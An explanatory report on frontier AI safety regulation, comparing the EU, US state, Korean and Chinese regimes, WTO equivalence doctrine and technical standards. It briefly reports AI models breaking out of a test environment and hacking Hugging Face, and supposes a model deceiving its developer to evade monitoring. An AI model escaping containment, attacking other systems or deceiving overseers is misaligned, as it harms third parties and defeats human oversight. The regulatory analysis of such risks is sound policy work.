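# Equivalent outcomes and common technical standards in frontier AI safety regulation

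## Why one AI model faces several sets of safety rules

Frontier AI safety regulation is the body of law that governs the most capable AI models and aims to prevent large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time; the best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and often release the same one in many countries on the same day. The European Union, several American states, South Korea and China each set their own rules. No international body licenses frontier models, so a developer that sells in all of these places has to satisfy each regulator separately.

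Jurisdictions can deal with the overlap in two ways. Under equivalence, one jurisdiction decides that another's rules, though different, achieve what its own are intended to achieve. Under harmonisation, several jurisdictions or companies adopt the same requirement, threshold or test method. Whether either could work for frontier models depends on what the current rules require. Most require some version of a routine that developers first worked out for themselves.

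### From a test to a decision

Developers cannot tell from a model's design what dangerous abilities it will have. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and developers find out what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when a user works around its safeguards. For example, biologists might grade the model's advice on growing a dangerous virus, or testers might put it in a mock company network and see how far it breaks in. The result also depends on the testers, because the same model will usually score higher with better prompts, more tools and more computing power. Using these methods to draw out a model's abilities is called elicitation.

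To decide which scores are too high, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model gives someone with basic scientific training real help towards a biological weapon. Safeguards against harm include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, and protecting the model's weights from theft.

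A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It commits the company to test the model, compare the result with the capability threshold, apply the safeguards if the model has reached it, and report the outcome, in that order. The major developers had such policies before any law required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, and made the routine compulsory. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the developer's thresholds, the safeguards that follow from its assessments, and the review before a release.

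The word "threshold" has two other uses in this field. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm above which a regulator or company treats a risk as unacceptable, such as a given yearly chance of a given number of deaths. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that brings a model under a rule. Lawmakers count it in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the two figures in use are 10^25 and 10^26. They use compute as a rough stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities.

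### One release, several regulators

Suppose a company in San Francisco with annual revenue of $5 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it to customers worldwide on 15 December 2026.

In its home state of California, the company must comply with SB 53. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. By release day, the company must have a framework on its website. It must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and if the model contributed in one of a few listed ways, such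 as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds instead of fixing a level of safety. The published framework is binding, and a developer that breaks it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a guide to these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning. Regulators know too little to prescribe good practice, so the law leaves the practice to the companies, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check.

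A model offered to customers in Paris or Warsaw falls under the EU's AI Act. The Act's safety duties start at 10^25 training operations, although the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or apply the duties to one below it. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in particular its Safety and Security chapter (the Code), which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

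A signatory gives the AI Office its framework and, before the model reaches the European market, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. California has no equivalent to this report. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model.

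These European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For the company in this example, 3% comes to $150 million, compared with California's $1 million. The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

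South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its implementing decree applies the safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

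China regulates AI by type of service rather than by training compute. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services open to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of the assessment concerns unlawful content, which the American laws do not cover. The big American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so the San Francisco company would probably never be subject to these rules. A Chinese developer with customers in Europe would be subject to both the Chinese and the European rules.

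The British and American governments test frontier models, but neither has a law that requires developers to take part. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models before release by agreement with their developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has similar agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The country still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The White House Accord that leading companies signed in September 2026 is a non-binding pledge.

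Seventeen days after the release, on 1 January 2027, two more laws begin to apply to the same model. New York's RAISE Act copies California's definitions nearly word for word, but requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting duties by regulation, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois uses the same definitions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file from 2027. From 2028, it must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. METR points out that this auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether the model is safe.

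| Regime | Who comes under it | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who enforces | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | Models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions both ways | Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, security; under the Code, a framework and a model report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | European Commission, through the AI Office | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
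| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Public framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California in more detail, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
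| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations and above | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident-handling system | No fixed number of hours in the Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force; grace period on fines |
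| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services open to the public | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content controls | None specific to frontier models | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | In force since August 2023 |
| UK and US federal testing | Developers that agree to take part | Access for government testers | None | Nobody; voluntary | Under way |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Congress may still replace them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, uses the same 10^26 threshold, and its original version would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. One of its two sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called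 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The rules differ more in what counts as an incident than in the deadlines shown in the table. Suppose thieves copy the model's weights and nobody gets hurt. A signatory of the Code must report the breach to the AI Office within five days. In all three states, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company would probably not have to report it to them. Now suppose that in ordinary use the model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe but does no damage. The state laws require a report. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm done, so it is unclear which of them would apply.

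General law also applies, so a company could meet every requirement in the table and still be sued. The New York and Illinois statutes expressly provide that their duties are in addition to those under other laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and in November California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

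### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine of these texts: six American state bills, the Code, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, the developer keeps a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the model's risks and mitigates them. Nearly all the texts also require security for the model's weights. They differ on outside evaluation. Legislators in both California and New York added a requirement for it to their bills at some stage and later removed it.

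CSIS attributes the agreement among the nine texts to the same people and companies taking part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, backed an earlier California bill and, after the governor vetoed it, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that frameworks reduce risk than nine independent findings would be, and CSIS itself describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. The agreement still helps developers, who can use one set of internal procedures as the starting point for every regulator.

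CSIS found that the regimes differ in which businesses have duties, which models are large enough to be covered, which risks count and how severe an outcome must be. On size, it used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three largest date from 2025, so the list almost certainly misses newer models, but the 10^25 threshold still covers considerably more models than the 10^26 threshold. On risks, the Code and the state laws all address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Code adds large-scale harmful manipulation.

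On outcomes, CSIS compares the American threshold of more than 50 casualties with a European list that includes the death of one person. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the European list defines incidents that a developer must report, while the American threshold defines risks it must plan for. California also requires a report when loss of control of a model injures a single person. Even so, the EU regime covers more kinds of harm.

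At 3 × 10^26 operations, the model in the example is above every compute threshold in the table, so the dispute over size does not affect it. However, regulators want the same facts for different purposes. Regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul all want to know whether the model can help somebody build a biological weapon, and the company would rather run that test once. But the AI Office will use the result to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while California's Attorney General will use it to judge whether the company kept to its own framework. The question is whether jurisdictions can rely on the same safety evaluations and thresholds while keeping their own rules on which models and harms they cover and how much risk they tolerate.

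## What it means for two different rules to be equivalent

If the European AI Office decided that South Korea's risk-assessment duties, though different from the Code's, protect people just as well, it would be finding the two sets of duties equivalent. A developer that had satisfied the South Korean ministry would then not have to prove the same thing again to the AI Office. To decide this, the AI Office would have to settle what both sets of rules are for, how close their results must be, what evidence counts, and who can make the decision and later withdraw it. Trade negotiators faced the same questions in the 1990s and chose a stronger answer for food than for most other goods.

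### How trade law defines it

Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) sets the rule for food safety and animal and plant health. An importing country must accept an exporting country's measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's level of protection. That level is the amount of risk the importer will tolerate after its rules apply. The exporter must also let the importer's officials inspect and test.

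For example, one country might require cheesemakers to heat their milk, while another lets them use raw milk if they age the cheese for months. The importing country states how much contamination it tolerates, and the exporting country supplies bacterial counts from its aged cheese. If the counts are low enough, the importing country has to recognise the ageing rule as equivalent to its own.

The committee of governments that oversees the agreement added guidance in 2001 (compiled in WTO 2021). The importing government should explain the purpose of its measure, name the risk, state its level of protection, and supply the risk assessment or international standard behind the measure. It should normally answer a request to recognize equivalence within six months. Recognition can cover a single measure or a whole national system.

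For most other goods, countries promised much less. Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) requires them only to "give positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, if they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own.

| Part of the decision | SPS Agreement, Article 4 | TBT Agreement, Article 2.7 |
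|---|---|---|
| Objective compared | The importer's level of protection | The objectives of the importer's own regulations |
| Degree of sameness | Measures may differ but must achieve that level | Regulations may differ but must "adequately fulfil" the objectives |
| Evidence | Objective proof from the exporter, plus access for inspectors | Whatever satisfies the importer |
| Who decides | The importer, which must accept if the exporter proves its case | The importer, which only has to consider the request |

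Neither article specifies how a recognition ends. Under the 2001 guidance, an importer can take protective measures while it considers a request, and presumably it can still do so afterwards unless it has signed a binding agreement. Under the UK government's *Chapter 5*, the food-safety chapter of a British trade agreement, an importer that refuses a request must give its reasons.

Lawyers disagree about whether an exporter must match the level of protection the importing country announces or the level its rules achieve, which may be lower. On one reading, which builds on a WTO appeal ruling about salmon imports into Australia, the exporter must reach the announced level, so an importer could reject a foreign rule that protects people better than its own. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, argue that matching what the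 importer's measures achieve should be enough. The committee's guidance and the negotiating history both support this view. The dispute would matter a good deal for AI, where a legislature might announce a goal of no catastrophes and nobody knows how close its rules come to achieving it.

Even the stronger article has led to few recognition decisions. Delev and Greaves Siew count 36 since 1995, and only 11 notifications of such decisions to the committee. The mismatch suggests that the records are incomplete, but 36 is a small number for an organisation with more than 160 members. They attribute it to the burden of proof, since an importer may refuse recognition until the exporter has made its case, and can always dispute the evidence. More scientific evidence does not necessarily help. In the long dispute over growth hormones in beef, American regulators relied on risk assessments that found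 the meat safe, while the EU relied on precaution. The two sides settled in 2009 with an import quota, without agreeing on the risk.

### Whether trade law covers an AI model

The SPS Agreement covers pests, diseases and contaminants, so it cannot apply to frontier models directly and can only serve as a template. Whether the TBT Agreement applies is less clear, because it covers all industrial and agricultural products but excludes services. A developer seems to be supplying a service when an office worker in Warsaw sends a question to a model on a server in Ohio, but the model looks more like a good when a developer publishes its weights for download or a carmaker builds it into a car.

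Governments have acted as if the TBT Agreement might apply. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT committee in November 2021. In March 2022, China used the committee to object to the draft's broad definition of AI and to regulators' access to source code. Soprana (2024) argues in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* that the Act meets the WTO's test for a technical regulation, because it applies to identifiable products, lays down their characteristics and is mandatory. This evidence is weaker for frontier models, because lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after the notification.

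Other scholars doubt that the rules for goods fit AI. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026) describes AI's legal classification as unresolved, rejects a general "goods" label and starts from the law on services. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers WTO rules unsuited to governing AI and finds the AI Act hard to assess under them.

Whether online access to a model counts as a service affects how far a country can demand that others accept its safety rules. The WTO's agreement on services has an article on recognising qualifications, licences and "requirements met". According to Nicolaïdis, in *Managed Mutual Recognition*, it encourages countries to recognise these by agreement or on their own initiative. It does not oblige them to do so, however good the evidence. So if online access is a service, the developer's home country probably has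 no claim in trade law to have its safety rules accepted abroad. Each jurisdiction would then decide for itself whether to treat those rules as equivalent.

### Terms that people use for the same thing

Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each party accepts the other's rules, test results or certificates. Equivalence can be one-sided, since the EU could accept South Korea's rules without South Korea accepting the EU's. Mutual recognition also does not require the two sides' rules to be equivalent. Under Article 6.3 of the WTO's TBT Agreement, countries can agree to accept each other's test results while keeping their own requirements, so a laboratory in Seoul could certify a product against the European rule.

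A deemed-compliance rule counts compliance with another law as compliance with this one. It is a natural way to put an equivalence decision into effect, but a legislature can also write one just to save companies paperwork, without asking whether the other law protects people equally well. A regulator can go further and exempt foreign firms outright. *Magnificent Seven*, an article on cross-border finance, treats exemption and equivalence as separate ways of freeing a firm from the host country's rules.

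"Interoperability" is the loosest of these terms. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries write the same standard into their laws. They treat it as effectively the same as harmonisation, since both simplify the rules that companies face. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) uses the word for a programme that includes both mutual recognition and the alignment of national laws with international standards. A government that wants to keep its own rules will care which of the two it is agreeing to, because recognition lets laws stay different while alignment makes them more alike.

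Identical rules need no finding of equivalence, because there is no difference to excuse. But they do not guarantee identical protection. The same rule could protect people more in New York than in California if New York's enforcement office were larger or more determined.

### Outcomes, duties and procedures

Two regimes can be equivalent in their outcomes, in the duties they place on companies, or in their procedures for checking compliance. For the theft of model weights, a regulator comparing outcomes asks how often thieves succeed under each regime and how much harm follows. A regulator comparing duties asks whether both laws make the developer defend its weights against the same kinds of attacker. A regulator comparing procedures asks whether both laws require, for example, a yearly outside audit and a prompt report of any breach. Regimes that match in one of these ways may differ in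 another, since a company can pass every audit and still have its weights stolen.

Trade law tends to favour rules that specify outcomes. Under Article 2.8 of the WTO's TBT Agreement, countries must write their regulations in terms of performance rather than design wherever appropriate. A performance rule might require a fire door to hold back flames for thirty minutes, while a design rule would fix its material and thickness. Under the performance rule, a foreign door of unfamiliar design can qualify, because a laboratory can test how long it holds back flames. Article 6.1 covers procedures and requires countries to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own.

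Schemes meant to compare outcomes often end up comparing duties and procedures, because those are what officials can see. This happens even with food, where laboratories can measure outcomes by counting bacteria. The WTO committee's guidance on faster recognition lists three kinds of relevant experience: the importer's knowledge of and confidence in the exporter's authority, any past evaluation of the exporter's inspection system, and the available science. The first two concern the regulators rather than the food. Delev and Greaves Siew likewise conclude that trust between agencies is a precondition for wider recognition.

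A frontier AI law may not name an outcome at all. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so California has no stated level of protection to compare a foreign rule against. WTO judges have said that a country's measures can reveal its level of protection if it has not declared one, although Delev and Greaves Siew find that panels have applied this idea inconsistently. In California's case, inferring the level from the law would lead back to whatever each company wrote in its own framework.

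An official could still compare the frameworks, reports and incident deadlines under SB 53 and the Code. This comparison of duties and procedures would help developers see which work they could reuse, but it would not show that people in California and Europe are equally safe.

### Guarded weights or vetted customers

Two regimes might both aim to stop frontier models from causing mass casualties. Regime A requires developers to protect model weights well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but lets anyone buy access to the model. Regime B has ordinary security rules for the weights, but lets developers sell access only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Whether the two are equivalent depends on which harm is being considered.

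To compare protection against theft, regulators could hire the same team of skilled attackers to target developers in both regimes, with the same budget and time, and record how close they get to the weights. Regime A should do better, because vetting customers does little against theft. A thief who has the weights needs no account and can train away the model's refusals. Even if regime B's developers guard their weights well, the law doesn't require them to, and they could stop. The fair comparison is therefore with the least careful developer that regime B's law permits.

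Misuse by customers needs a separate test, because even strong protection of the weights does not stop someone who pays for access. Testers could pose as buyers under both regimes, some with false identities, and count how many obtain an account and how many of those get dangerous help despite the model's safeguards. Regime B should do better on this test, unless its identity checks are easy to fool or its developers relax the safeguards for customers they trust.

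Neither rule addresses loss of control well. No customer was involved when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, so vetting customers would not have helped. Security around the weights might stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, but a model can do damage while running on its developer's own machines. The relevant evidence would be tests of whether the model tries to evade oversight and whether the developer's monitoring catches it. If neither law requires such monitoring, the two regimes may be equivalent on this point only because both offer very little protection.

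Whether strength against one harm can make up for weakness against another depends on how the regulator has defined its objective, so science cannot settle it. Suppose, with invented figures, that regime A leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe through theft and a 0.5% chance through misuse by customers, while regime B leaves 0.5% and 0.1%. The total is about 0.6% in both. A regulator that cares only about the total should accept either regime, but one that has set a limit of 0.2% for each route should accept neither.

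Refusing recognition also protects a country less with AI models than with food. Turning away a foreign cheese keeps its bacteria out, but a country that turns away a foreign model is still exposed to it, because a thief can use stolen weights from anywhere and a customer in a country with lax rules can attack people in one with strict rules. Refusal mainly gives the regulator leverage over a developer that wants to sell in its market.

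### When the harm is too rare to have a record

Hired attackers and pretend customers can show how well a defence holds up in a test, but regulators would need a record of catastrophes to learn how test results relate to deaths. Almost no such record exists for harm on this scale, and regulators would not learn much by waiting. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take about 300 years without one.

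Telling two regimes apart is even harder. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under regime A and 2% under regime B, there is a 74% chance that neither has one in ten years. Their records would then be identical, even though B is twice as dangerous. In reality the evidence would be even weaker, because developers replace their models every few months and sell the same models under both regimes.

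Less serious incidents, such as thefts of model weights that nobody exploits, happen more often and could help in comparing outcomes. But the regimes would have to count the same kinds of incidents, and the Code and the American state laws already differ on stolen weights.

With so little evidence, the outcome more or less depends on which side has the burden of proof. An exporter that must prove equal protection, as under Article 4, will fail. If the importer must instead prove that the foreign rule is worse, it will also fail and will have to accept the rule.

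Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement suggests a compromise. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt provisional measures based on the available information, but it must seek better information and review the measures within a reasonable time. The article covers restrictions, but a regulator could recognize foreign rules on the same terms. It might accept regime A's rules on theft and regime B's rules on misuse for two years each, and stop accepting them sooner if test results worsen or the foreign law changes. A developer from regime A would still have to vet its customers, but would not have to prove its security twice.

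A review date does little good if the first sign of failure is a catastrophe. For the worst harms, a cautious regulator could reasonably require developers both to secure their model weights and to vet their customers, whatever their home country requires. For other harms, provisional recognition seems workable, but only if both regimes run the same tests. Otherwise a difference in scores might reflect the testers' skill and budget rather than how well each rule protects people.

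## What common technical standards do, and which exist for frontier AI

A common technical standard can cover vocabulary, test methods, thresholds, safeguards or management processes, and agreement on one does not settle the others. For example, two regulators that run the same safety test can still disagree about which score is too high, what the developer must then do, and who in the company must make sure it happens.

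### Five things that can be common

Definitions are the easiest standards to agree on. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 22989, a set of definitions for AI. But their series on testing AI was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

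Regulators can use the same test and still set different thresholds. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how one family of robustness tests could serve both a hospital triage tool and a railway system, with different pass marks for each. Pass marks could also differ between countries. Suppose the European AI Office and the South Korean ministry both use the same test of how much a model can help with biological weapons. The AI Office might want extra safeguards once the model answers 40% of the questions as well as an expert, while the ministry might want them only at 60% (the figures are invented).

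If both settled on 50%, they could still differ on safeguards. The AI Office might want the developer to vet its customers, while the ministry might accept a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

Two developers can also run the same filter under different management, and it protects people less if the manager who can switch it off also has to meet a sales target. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that companies assign responsibility for risk quite differently. At Anthropic, one officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether some measures were sufficient. OpenAI had a safety advisory group, and a board committee oversaw the work.

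Companies can have the same management processes and still differ in other ways. The Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Two companies could assign capable people to all four and still choose very different thresholds.

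### Floors, ceilings and international standards

Governments that agree on a common requirement also have to decide whether any of them may go further. Under full harmonisation, every jurisdiction applies the same requirement and none may add to it. Under minimum harmonisation, every jurisdiction must meet the requirement but may exceed it. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline under minimum harmonisation but would have to give it up under full harmonisation. Much of the argument over whether the FRONTIER Act should override state laws is about this choice.

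Minimum standards suit thresholds and safeguards, because a country can ask for more without undermining the agreement for the others. They work badly for test methods. A model usually scores higher when testers give it more time and better tools than the common method prescribes, and nobody can then tell whether it is more dangerous than a model tested with the common method. A country that wants a tougher test would do better to run the common one first and then add its own.

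Trade law encourages governments to start from common standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO's TBT Agreement requires countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, if these exist or are nearly finished. Countries may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi say this exception is broad and leads to divergence in practice.

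The article probably has little effect on frontier AI for now. It is unclear whether the TBT Agreement covers access to a model, and there is no established international standard for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If ISO and IEC published one and the agreement applied, a government that preferred its own test would have to be ready to explain why the international one was not good enough.

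### How the EU gives a standard legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated what a product must achieve and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for a standard. Experts write a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. An annex shows which legal provision each requirement in the draft is meant to cover. The Commission then checks the final text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

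That publication turns the document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows it is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. A company can comply in some other way, but then it must show that its method is adequate. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw it.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider of AI systems organises its work so that the systems meet the law. The draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced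 publication of the revised text in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's reference to the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, more than five years after the committee began work.

The other standards in the set are even later. In October 2025, the two organisations adopted what they called exceptional measures, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target. In July 2026, the documents on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias were all still drafts.

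The delay in standards has already changed the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as certain medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* sets out. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than lawmakers had expected because standards were late and national authorities were set up late. Lawmakers had relied on standards that were meant to make compliance easier but did not exist yet.

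None of these standards covers the safety duties for frontier models. The Commission's requests to JTC 21 concern only high-risk systems. Article 40 of the AI Act also allows requests covering general-purpose models, but the Commission is waiting to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. It does not appear to have made such a request by December 2026. Until a harmonised standard exists, Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on the Code to show compliance.

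### ISO/IEC 42001 and what it leaves out

The best-known international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A company that adopts it sets a policy for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, and reviews and improves its procedures. An outside body can audit and certify the company. Some developers, including Anthropic, have begun to use the standard, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low take-up of international AI standards in general.

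An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of deciding on capability thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities and protection for its model weights. The standard does not set requirements for any of these, so the certificate gives a regulator little evidence of whether the company's decisions are good.

The European Commission concluded that the standard could not satisfy even the AI Act's quality-management duty. It found that the two management systems differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so losing a major customer could count as a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense and still leave the public exposed to harm.

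CEN and CENELEC circulated ISO/IEC 42001 in early 2026 for adoption as a European standard, even though it was difficult to agree on what its central term should mean in law. ETUC notes that they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it would give no presumption of conformity.

### What developers' frameworks and risk standards could take from each other

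Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established risk standards, including the general standard ISO 31000, the AI standard ISO/IEC 23894 and a standard for medical devices. The frameworks were stronger on matters specific to frontier AI. They named dangerous capabilities in advance and set out when to test for them, and some provided for outside testing or for reporting serious incidents. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and risk standards rarely call for outside testing.

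The frameworks were weaker on reasoning, and often did not explain why a threshold was set where it was or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also vague about whether the people responsible for safety would get enough staff and money. Risk standards require a company to work through these questions, but they are too abstract to guide an engineer in testing a frontier model.

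Common thresholds are hard to set when companies don't say how much harm their scores represent, because a regulator cannot tell whether two companies' highest thresholds mark the same level of danger. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to justify their thresholds and tie them to the severity and likelihood of harm. They also want developers to decide beforehand what actions each result can lead to, such as strengthening safeguards or not releasing the model. Companies revise their frameworks often, so some of the gaps found in October 2025 may have closed since.

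### Work aimed at frontier models

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US body accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is working on a formal standard for this purpose. In June 2026, it invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join project 594202x, a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. The framework is meant to cover the whole process of managing those risks, which include cyberattacks and biological threats, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The announcement gave no completion date.

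An INCITS standard would be voluntary, but it could matter in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a company that did not follow a finished American standard would probably have to explain why.

Britain is starting with practices rather than a formal standard. On 12 October 2026, its AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the technical practices the institute considers most urgent and how the institute will develop them with industry. A standards body could later adopt the practices that work well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the institute, also publishes guidance on testing.

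The British work depends on developers giving access to their models, which the government cannot compel. In September 2026, the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The following month, a minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An institute that loses access for a few months could recommend practices for models that developers have already replaced.

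| Document | What it makes common | Position in December 2026 | Written for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published 2022 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Test methods | In development as of July 2026 | No |
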